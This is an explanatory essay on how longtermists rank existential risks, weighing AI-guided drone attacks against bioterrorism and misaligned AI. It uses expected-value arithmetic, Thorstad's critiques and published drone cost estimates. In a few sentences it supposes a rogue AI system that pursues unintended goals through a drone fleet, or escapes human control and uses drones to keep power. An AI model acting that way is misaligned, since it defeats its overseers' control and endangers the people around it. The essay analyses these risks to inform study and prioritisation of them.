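# Drone attacks, bioterrorism and AI in existential-risk prioritisation

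## What makes a risk existential?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The concept matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and to many effective altruists, whose movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. People in both groups often rank dangers by how much they threaten humanity's whole future, usually putting AI first and deliberately made pandemics second.

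Lists of existential risks seldom include drones, even though armed drones kill people in wars now, while the AI takeovers and civilisation-ending plagues at the top of the rankings have not happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to found the field, and Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave eleven headings for ways in which intelligent life on Earth could come to a sudden end. They include a badly programmed superintelligence and a genetically engineered pathogen, but not drones. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, included a part on hostile acts, with chapters on nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism. Both lists predate cheap drones, so the omission proves little. But Toby Ord's list in *The Precipice* (2020) came after cheap drones and also omits them. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) summarise it in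 *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Ord's sources of risk are natural hazards, nuclear weapons, biology, environmental damage, unaligned AI and unknown future risks.

Bioterrorism and AI are usually ranked above drone attacks as existential risks because humanity might not recover from them. After a drone attack ends, the survivors can rebuild. A pathogen can keep spreading without further effort by the attacker, and people who lost control of a powerful AI system might never regain it. On this account, drones affect the long-term future mainly through their effects on war and political power. Each step is open to dispute, but the reasoning explains why the number of present deaths does not settle the ranking.

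### Definitions and thresholds

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity. He called a harm endurable if its victims could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it killed them or crippled them for good. Under this scheme, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk and a genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is global and terminal, because its bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

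Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, extended the scope of a risk to include future generations, so that an existential catastrophe is one that crushes all or nearly all of them. He also named four classes of existential catastrophe. The first is human extinction. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In flawed realisation, they reach it in a form that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects but later lose those prospects permanently. The last three do not require everyone to die, so a weapon that could never kill everyone might still qualify by helping a terrible regime stay in power forever. Ord defines an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm ...", which Bucknall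 and Dori-Hacohen read as also covering stagnation, unrecoverable collapse and dystopia.

Philosophers still argue about what "potential" means. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions, including the choice between loss of potential and loss of expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed). This choice can change whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a drone war cut humanity's chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 40%. That future would still be attainable, so on a strict reading humanity's potential would survive. But half the expected value from that future would be lost, so someone who defines existential catastrophe by expected value could say that one had already happened.

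Bostrom counts a danger as an existential risk if people cannot rule out a terminal outcome given what they know at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test, when some feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but he still counts the test as an existential risk of its day. By this definition, a lack of proof that drones could cause a terminal outcome is not enough to exclude them, so it is more useful to ask how probable that outcome is.

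A global catastrophic risk is less severe than an existential risk. It is a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic define it loosely as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion. They leave the range in between vague and saw no need for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing their book, took the definition to be roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

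For most of the dangers in that literature the vagueness is harmless, since a full nuclear war would meet any threshold. But plausible military AI scenarios involve hundreds of thousands or a few million deaths, a range in which it is unclear whether the label applies. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke therefore set their own working threshold in a chapter on military AI as a global catastrophic risk. They require at least one million deaths, spread over several world regions, from one event or a directly connected series that may last anywhere from minutes to a few years. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. Affected people need not die, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

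An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the term from Ord and give the standard example of a war between great powers. Civilisation might survive such a war, but the war could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to pay for new and worse ones.

### One drone attack at three sizes

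Suppose that drones kill 10,000 people, or one million, or 100 million. The definitions sort the three cases as follows.

| People killed | Global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic? | Global catastrophe for Maas and colleagues? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No | No | Only if recovery fails |
| 1 million | Unsettled | Yes, if the deaths fall in several world regions within a few years | Only if recovery fails |
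| 100 million | Yes, if the damage is global in scale | Yes, on the same conditions | Only if recovery fails |

The regional condition is harder for a drone attack to meet than for a disease, because a pandemic crosses borders by itself. A drone attack that killed a million people in one city would be one of the worst crimes in history, but it would still fall outside the definition that Maas and colleagues use.

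The last column never changes, however far the death toll rises. With about eight billion people alive, an attack that killed 100 million would leave 7.9 billion. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population, and in his earlier paper he had already classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. He is willing to go much further than that. Even if a thermonuclear war brought down global civilisation, he thinks one might expect people to rebuild it eventually, and so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse owes an account of why recovery would not happen. (The historical evidence here is thinner than it looks, because no past disaster wrecked every region at once.)

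A drone attack could conceivably cause an existential catastrophe by setting off a nuclear war or by letting the attackers take power and never lose it. The attack's death toll would then be no guide to whether the catastrophe was existential. A regime that killed 10,000 people with drones and then ruled the whole world permanently could be an existential catastrophe, even though Bostrom and Cirkovic use 10,000 deaths as an example of a toll too small for a global catastrophe. In Bostrom's view, a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasted a decade would not be existential, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

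Some readers object to sorting atrocities this way. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide belongs among existential threats on Bostrom's own terms, since its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the earth permanently. Part of the reply is that wanting a permanent change is different from achieving one. But some perpetrators have succeeded, and Bostrom himself mentions the annihilation of several Native American peoples as a terminal harm, though a local one. It is still disputed whether the permanent loss of one people is a "drastic" loss to humanity's potential. A death toll cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what one values in the future. Bostrom acknowledges that the seriousness of a risk depends on an evaluation.

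### Kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers machines that differ in who decides to strike and in whether they work together. In an AI-guided drone under human command, software may steer the aircraft and pick out likely targets, but a person gives the order to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not be an aircraft or a recent invention. Maas and colleagues note that navies fired homing torpedoes in the Second World War, and that dozens of countries have for years protected their ships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. They describe a spectrum of automatic, automated and autonomous operation, so where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice.

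A drone swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate with one another. A swarm is not necessarily autonomous, since a human commander can approve each target, and a thousand autonomous drones that take no account of each other are not a swarm.

Human command limits the scale of killing because each decision takes time and the person making it can refuse. Autonomy removes that limit, and coordination lets many machines divide up an area or overwhelm a defence together. The scenarios in which drones kill millions therefore mostly assume large numbers of autonomous weapons. Casualty figures from wars in which people approve the strikes are weak evidence for or against those scenarios.

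### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structure

The same drone can also kill for quite different reasons. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers of AI by cause into four categories:

- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause. Someone sets out to do harm with an AI system, for instance by sending drones into a crowd. This is what most writers call misuse.
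- **AI race** has a structural cause. Two rival armies each cut back human review of strikes because the other has done so, and a border skirmish grows into a war that neither government wanted.
- **Organisational risks** are accidental. A developer skips a round of testing, and the drone's software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher.
- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause, located in the system itself. An AI system in charge of a drone fleet pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, and uses the fleet to get it. The common name for this is misalignment.

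The drone examples are illustrations added to their scheme. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better testing would help in the bus case but not against the terrorist, whose drones work as designed. In the arms race, neither army can safely slow down alone, so the two need an agreement.

Researchers disagree about how to classify drones. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism under malicious use but autonomous weapons under the AI race because, they argue, military competition drives governments to build them. Grey and Segerie put both under misuse, one of their three main categories alongside misalignment and systemic risks. They treat accidents as something that makes the risks in all three categories worse. They also report an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into a single category.

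This partly explains why drones have no entry of their own. Ord's list includes unaligned AI, which would cover a catastrophe in which an AI system escaped human control and used drones to hold on to power. If people ordered the killing, it would count as war, which Ord treats as a risk factor. Drones fall under a broader heading in both cases, so their absence from a list is not good evidence that its author thinks them harmless.

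### Comparing problems

Donors need to know more than the size of each danger to decide where to give. Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale (how much good would come from solving the problem), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it). 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, uses these criteria in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It estimates that choosing the right problem could multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold.

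One common way to make the idea precise is as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness, and the middle terms cancel. Take two invented problems. Solving A would do 100 units of good, and the world spends $10 billion a year on it. Solving B would do 10 units of good, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. Suppose that doubling either budget would solve a tenth of the problem, and that smaller increases work in proportion. An extra $1 million then raises A's budget by 0.01% and does 0.001 units of good. The same money raises B's budget by 10% and does 0.1 units, a hundred times more, even though B is a tenth the size of A. The proportionality is a simplification. Some problems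 need a large effort before there is any progress, and for those a small budget can also mean that extra money would achieve little.

80,000 Hours says that climate change receives over ten times more investment than engineered pandemics, which it considers potentially more destructive. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while many other risks have tens of people each. It still ranks the risks of advanced AI first, including dictators' use of AI to concentrate power, and drones could well play a part in that.

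Drones rate differently on each of the three factors. Longtermists rate them low on scale because, in their view, a massacre from which humanity can recover matters far less than the loss of every future generation. Neglectedness depends on the kind of work. Armies have reason to fund defences against drones, which threaten their soldiers today, but Maas and colleagues found that researchers on global catastrophic risk had given relatively little attention to military AI. The problem is not hopeless, since the same chapter cites blinding lasers and radiological weapons as cases in which states and activists slowed or limited a new kind of weapon. A donor could believe that drones are far less dangerous than engineered pandemics and still do more good by funding a campaign to restrict autonomous weapons, if that campaign were short of money and had a realistic chance of success.

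## Why does longtermism weigh extinction so far above mass death?

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to disagree. Bostrom quotes the passage in his 2013 paper and builds on it.

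Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, so he would be wrong if only the deaths counted. But the second war would also prevent every later human life. Parfit noted that Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. His comparison assumes that the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild.

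### Putting a number on the future

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the future could hold. He assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion (10^13) stars, so it could house 10^23 people at a time. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

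Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than the speed of technological development, although the argument might seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would forfeit all of it. He thinks cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, roughly because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. The reasoning assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up across people, and that a life does not count for less because it comes later.

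In his 2013 paper, Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be ten thousand trillion (10^16) future lives. His "maxipok" rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole, and grants that there are other moral ends.

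Some longtermists reject the Maxipok rule. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the rule would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or much worse, with little in between. Otherwise, people can do a great deal for the long-term future without changing the chance of an existential catastrophe. Under Maxipok, a drone war that left humanity free and flourishing, but with somewhat worse laws and institutions for the rest of its history, would count as no loss.

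Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made the general claim in 2021 and called it "strong longtermism". By their definition, quoted in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), every option that is close to best overall in today's most important decisions is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This is stronger than saying that the long-term future is one key priority among others. Preventing extinction is a leading example of an action that would fit the definition, though the definition does not mention it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that 10^14 people are still to come if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, and 10^36 if it settles the Milky Way.

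### A drone attack with a small extinction risk

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a drone attack that would kill one million people. The expected number of deaths is 1% of a million, or 10,000. Now suppose that the attack, if it happened, would also raise the chance of human extinction by one in a million, perhaps by starting a larger war. (All these probabilities are invented.) With 10^16 future lives at stake, the second effect costs

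0.01 × 0.000001 × 10^16 = 100,000,000 expected lives,

which is ten thousand times the direct toll. The indirect effect would still match the direct deaths if the attack raised the chance of extinction by only one in ten billion. With the smaller estimate of 10^14 future lives, the indirect effect would cost a million expected lives, a hundred times the direct toll.

A longtermist who accepts this sum will want to know what a drone attack might lead to before asking how many people it would kill. But the sum cannot show that drones raise extinction risk at all. It would also magnify the importance of a coup, a trade dispute or a chemical spill, since nobody can rule out that any of these changes the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. Ranking drones against pandemics or AI requires estimating how much each changes that chance, which cannot be inferred from the size of the future.

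### If the danger continues

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that one should maximise expected value. He objects to the figure of 10^16 future people, which is how many could live on Earth if humanity survived for ten million centuries. If each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At a risk of 20% a century, close to what many longtermists estimate for this one, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 1% chance of lasting twenty. The expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is only four when r is 20%.

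Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates Bostrom's figure on this basis. The table applies his results for constant risks of 0.1%, 1% and 20% to the drone attack. The last row is for a risk of 20% in the next century and 0.01% in every century after that.

| Extinction risk per century, after this one | Expected future lives | Expected lives lost through the attack's effect on extinction risk |
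|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10^16 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 10^12 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10^11 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4 × 10^9 | 40 |
| 20% for one century, then 0.01% | 8 × 10^12 | 80,000 |

The direct toll is 10,000 expected deaths in every row. At a constant risk of 0.1%, the direct deaths and the effect on extinction risk matter equally. At 20%, the direct deaths matter 250 times as much. So the original calculation's conclusion holds only if humanity is quite safe later on.

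Oddly, arguing that existential risk is high does not strengthen the case for reducing it in Thorstad's simplest model. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and these effects cancel out. A cut of a fixed size, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the risk is higher. Assuming that life will keep improving does not help much. Even if the value of a century grew with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

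*Three mistakes* shows how much this can matter. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% a century and assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He takes about $100 as a benchmark for the best global health charities.

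Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay near the number the planet can support. Fertility is falling in most of the world, and he cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. If 30 billion people are still to be born, the drone attack's effect on extinction risk would amount to an expected loss of 300 future lives. But nobody can forecast birth rates over thousands of years, and Thorstad notes that a population of digital minds might grow very differently.

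### The time of perils

People who believe that existential risk is high now usually defend a high value for the future with the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that this risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present dangerous period. The last row of the table uses a version of this hypothesis, and the indirect effect is again larger than the direct deaths, by eight to one.

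The hypothesis requires a short dangerous period as well as a tiny later risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% a century during the perils and 0.01% a century afterwards. The cut is worth 160 times the value of the present century if the perils last two centuries, 27 times if they last ten, and a tenth if they last fifty, because humanity would then almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

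Ord believes that the dangerous period will be short. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts existential risk this century at about one in six and says that humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at that level. Either people reduce the risk or the period ends in catastrophe. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish which ending is more likely or how low the risk would fall.

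Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting a lasting fall in risk and finds none of them strong enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how that would reduce the risk so much so quickly. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids, but a small colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence or people who meant to spread a pathogen there too. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, which is a large omission because many longtermists expect it to.

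Another reply does not require confidence in the time of perils. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. This uncertainty changes the calculation a great deal. If someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century and gives the remaining 1% to a safe billion years, the expected number of future lives is about 10^14, and the drone attack's indirect effect reduces that number by a million. Even a one-in-ten-thousand credence in the safe future would make the indirect effect equal to the direct deaths.

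So Thorstad's calculation defeats the longtermist argument only for people who are almost certain that high risk will continue. But it means nearly all the expected value comes from a future that the person estimating it may think very unlikely.

### Tiny probabilities

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean giving too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Bostrom's larger estimates show how far this could go. He suggests the future could hold 10^52 lives of ordinary length if we count minds that run on computers. On that figure, the drone attack's indirect effect would match its direct toll if it raised the chance of extinction by one in 10^46. No conceivable evidence could support an estimate that precise. It would be just as hard to tell whether the effect was good or bad. A treaty against autonomous weapons might slightly reduce the chance of extinction, or slightly raise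 it by pushing armies towards something worse. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, as he thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives saved.

Longtermists can answer that the probabilities they care about are not tiny. One person's donation may change the chance of extinction by a minute amount, but a one-in-six risk is as large as the risks that people insure against. They can add that ignoring small probabilities can itself be dangerous. If a million people each made a separate decision with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and all of them ignored that risk because it was small, the chance of extinction would be 63%.

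These replies work well for AI and engineered pandemics, for which many researchers give estimates in whole percentage points, but they help less with drones. If the best available evidence is only that drones "might raise the risk by one in a million", that number could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, and any ranking based on it could be wrong too.

### People who do not yet exist

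The sum also depends on counting it as a loss when a happy person never comes into existence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it kills the people who are alive. In the drone example, eight billion people face an extra extinction risk of one in a hundred million, which comes to 80 expected deaths, and the direct toll is 125 times that number.

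In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered this view and agreed that it weakens his conclusion. Extinction would shorten the life of each person alive by about 40 years on average, a harm in the same range as those of poverty and disease. On this view, reducing the risk would be very important but would not outrank everything else. Bostrom's partial answer was that some people alive today might live long enough, through a singularity or a cure for ageing, to enjoy the benefits of settling space. If there is even a 1% chance of this, the expected benefit to them could be enormous, and extinction would destroy it. But the same people would also have reason to want new technology quickly, before they die of old age, so under this argument his rule that safety always comes before speed no longer holds.

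Person-affecting views have a well-known difficulty, because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will poison a town in 300 years. If the people in that town would never have existed under a different policy, it is hard to say whom the government has made worse off, yet most people think it has done something wrong. Philosophers who want to condemn the government often conclude that future people matter, whoever they turn out to be. They can still reject Bostrom's sum by holding that it matters how well future people live but not how many of them there are. Someone with that view might worry less about extinction than Bostrom does, and more about a permanent tyranny that used drones to keep power.

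### People whom weapons kill now

Many people object to the calculation before considering any of these theories. Drones are killing people in current wars, and it seems wrong to say that their deaths hardly matter compared with a one-in-a-million chance of affecting people who may never exist. Thorstad describes a related objection that, if the future is large enough, such reasoning seems to require people to divert money from fighting racial injustice or global poverty, which some would consider impermissible.

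The sum counts each life equally, whether present or future. Bostrom can also point out that maxipok guides only those who want to do impersonal good, and that it leaves room for other duties, such as those of a government to its own citizens. This is a fair defence of the philosophy, but a donor with a fixed budget must still choose between preventing extinction and preventing mass death. Thorstad answers that a pessimist about existential risk should find less conflict here, because people have less reason to act now for a future that will probably not happen.

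Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, try to avoid the conflict. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because, as a guide to public policy, it would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would not accept. They argue instead from the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the United States government already applies to road safety.

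They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, far more than the usual definitions require. They describe a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these would cut the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in the catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which is still more than the measures would cost.

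The least certain number is the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the measures would fail the test on the most cautious assumptions but pass it with the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%.

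Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy on these lines would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. If so, most of the practical priority given to AI and engineered pandemics can be justified without appealing to future generations, because both could kill billions of people who are alive now. Some other measures that longtermists want do need that appeal. Refuges to help civilisation recover from a collapse, for example, would do little for most living people, so Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future.

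Extinction also loses its special status if only people alive today count. The death of all eight billion is then 1.6 times as bad as the death of five billion, whereas on Parfit's view it could be a million times as bad. This means that preventing drone attacks can compete on cost per life saved. Cutting the worldwide risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each if the measures cost $400 billion. A programme certain to prevent the drone attack in the example would save 10,000 lives in expectation, so it would be the better buy if it cost less than about $800 million.

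## Could AI-guided drones kill everyone?

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of new technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill politicians and student activists. A fictional salesman promises that $25 million buys "enough to kill half a city", as Weber (2023) recounts in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*. Millions of people watched the film. Some critics thought it distracted from the greater danger of self-improving AI, and others doubted that such swarms were practical.

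### One drone per person

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), the existential-risk researcher Alexey Turchin asked how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that a self-destructing drone can kill only one person. Small camera drones then sold for as little as $30. At that price, 10 billion drones would cost $300 billion, and this would be enough only if every drone worked perfectly and started within reach of its victim. Turchin thought even a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon.

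The $300 billion figure leaves out most of the difficulties. A small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres, so something larger would have to carry the drones close to every person on Earth. At 100 grams each, 10 billion of them would weigh a million tonnes. Turchin thought small fuel engines might extend the range to 1,000 kilometres, but many islands are farther away than that. Drones that recharged from sunlight could roam a continent for years at perhaps 10 kilometres a day, but they could not cross an ocean. Armed drones also cost more than toy drones. The 31 homemade ones that attacked a Russian base in Syria cost about $200 each.

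Mass production would bring the price down. Turchin used a standard rule by which unit costs fall to a seventh when output rises a thousandfold, or by about 18% for each doubling. The starting point was a bulk price of just under $10, though this was for an unarmed toy. The rule reduces that to about $1.30 a drone, so tens of billions of drones would cost around $100 billion.

Defences add little to his total. He assumed that only a few thousand people would have first-rate shelters, and that most others could not stay in their basements for more than a few days. Killing someone on a warship or in a bunker might take hundreds of drones, but only a few million people would be in such places, so this adds about a billion drones, a tenth of the original number. The estimate does not account for governments organising the defence of whole cities.

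Turchin then went through five common objections and turned each into a condition for drones to become a global catastrophic risk:

- Each drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Superintelligence arrives at least several years after engineers have fitted AI as good as a self-driving car's into a small drone.
- The drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger carrier drones.
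- They can get through defences, and they outnumber the people they are hunting.
- Somebody builds enormous drone armies, and a war, a cyberattack or a mistaken command turns them on civilians.

He put the chance of extinction by this route at roughly 1%, but gave neither a time period nor a calculation, so the figure is best read as a guess. For comparison, five independent conditions with a 40% chance each would all hold about 1% of the time. The conditions here are not independent, though, because an arms race would simultaneously make drones cheaper, longer-ranged and harder to stop. Even if all five held, some people might survive in places that drones could not reach.

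Turchin concluded that drones alone are unlikely to cause extinction. A swarm that killed nine people in ten would be a global catastrophe, but humanity could survive it. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation during a world war fought with other weapons too.

His fifth condition is easier to meet than it looks, because nobody has to set out to kill everyone. Once a large enough robotic army exists, a very simple program could turn it against humanity by telling each machine to find a person, kill them and repeat. This would not take a superintelligence, and a hacker or a careless commander could start the program. It would still require billions of machines already spread around the world.

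### What a death costs

Smaller massacres look far more affordable. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute estimated that killing 100,000 people with drones would cost $40 million. He supposed that a mass-produced killer drone might cost $100. If only half of them succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200, which he doubled to $400 to allow for delivery. At that rate, the fictional salesman's $25 million would be enough to kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000.

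Aguirre compared this with a nuclear strike on San Francisco, which might kill 200,000 people. He estimated that nuclear warheads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each, after billions in development, so he judged the drones equally cost-effective and far cheaper to develop. He thought enough drones to kill 100,000 people could plausibly fit in one shipping container.

At the same price, one million deaths would cost $400 million, and killing all eight billion people alive would take 80,000 of Aguirre's containers and cost $3.2 trillion. That sum is about 3% of annual world output, using Aguirre's rough figure of $100 trillion, and 32 times Turchin's ceiling of $100 billion. With the same success rate and delivery cost, getting under the ceiling would require drones that cost about $3 each, which is close to the price in Turchin's first condition.

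A determined country could find $3.2 trillion over a few decades. But that figure, which is $400 multiplied by eight billion people, wrongly assumes that the last person is as easy to kill as the first.

### The last survivors

Suppose an attacker sends two drones after each of eight billion people, and every drone has an independent 50% chance of killing its target. A quarter of the targets, or two billion people, would survive both. Aguirre's average of one death for every two drones holds only if the attacker redirects drones from people who are already dead to people who are still alive. Without redirection, it would take 33 drones per person, or 264 billion drones costing about $53 trillion, to bring the expected number of survivors below one. Redirecting drones would save most of that money, but the attacker would have to know who was still alive and where they were.

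Even 33 drones per person would be too few, because the attempts are not independent. If one drone cannot reach a person, the next one usually can't either. If one person in a million lives somewhere inaccessible, 8,000 people will survive however many drones the attacker buys. Turchin's examples of such places are remote islands and nuclear submarines, whose crews can stay submerged for six months or more. The survivors would have to rebuild civilisation from nothing, and they might fail.

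Killing people would also become harder after the first attacks, because survivors would hide and governments would shoot at the drones and bomb the factories that make them. The $400 estimate best fits a surprise attack on a crowded place, and the cost per death would rise steeply as the number of survivors fell.

The number of people drones can kill therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of drones built and delivered, whereas a contagious pathogen multiplies inside its victims. In *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a talk hosted by the research centre START, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn compared swarms with chemical weapons and non-contagious biological weapons. A drone with a larger weapon could kill more than one person, but Maas and colleagues point out that the supply of weapons to put on the drones would then be the limit.

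### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

A weapon can fall far short of threatening humanity and still be a weapon of mass destruction. Russell, who worked on *Slaughterbots*, bases the comparison between drones and weapons of mass destruction on what computer scientists call scalability. In *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast, he explains that Google answers billions of queries by adding computers rather than people. Similarly, if no human has to supervise each attack, a buyer can kill more people just by buying more drones.

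Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reached a similar conclusion about armed, fully autonomous swarms because they could kill very large numbers of people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. On the podcast, he added that one drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others because members of a swarm share what they detect.

He thought swarms would be highly effective against unprotected people but poor at deterring an enemy state. Because there are many ways to defend against swarms, he thought nuclear weapons would remain the more reliable threat. In a comparison quoted by Maas and colleagues, he said swarms are unlikely to match the destructive power of most major nuclear weapons, let alone the Tsar Bomba, the largest hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested, but could equal the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Those bombs killed at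 least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Killing one million people would take about seven attacks as deadly as Hiroshima, and killing eight billion would take more than 57,000.

Kallenborn and Russell disagree about who could get such weapons. Kallenborn expects swarms of around a million drones, in the air, on land and at sea, to spread mainly among advanced states. In *Swarming Drones*, a handbook chapter, he notes that they need a strong industrial base and are vulnerable to interference with their information. Russell is more worried about small flying drones, which companies already sell. He expects them to spread as Kalashnikov rifles did, and says 75 million of those rifles are in private hands. If Russell is right, a terrorist group might one day be able to carry out an attack the size of Hiroshima, but a worldwide attack would still require the output of a large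 country.

Drones' ability to select their targets makes them more likely to be used but less suited to killing everyone. Aguirre notes that an attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, language or uniform and take over their land undamaged. This could appeal to a government planning genocide or conquest, but that government would have no reason to turn the drones on its own supporters.

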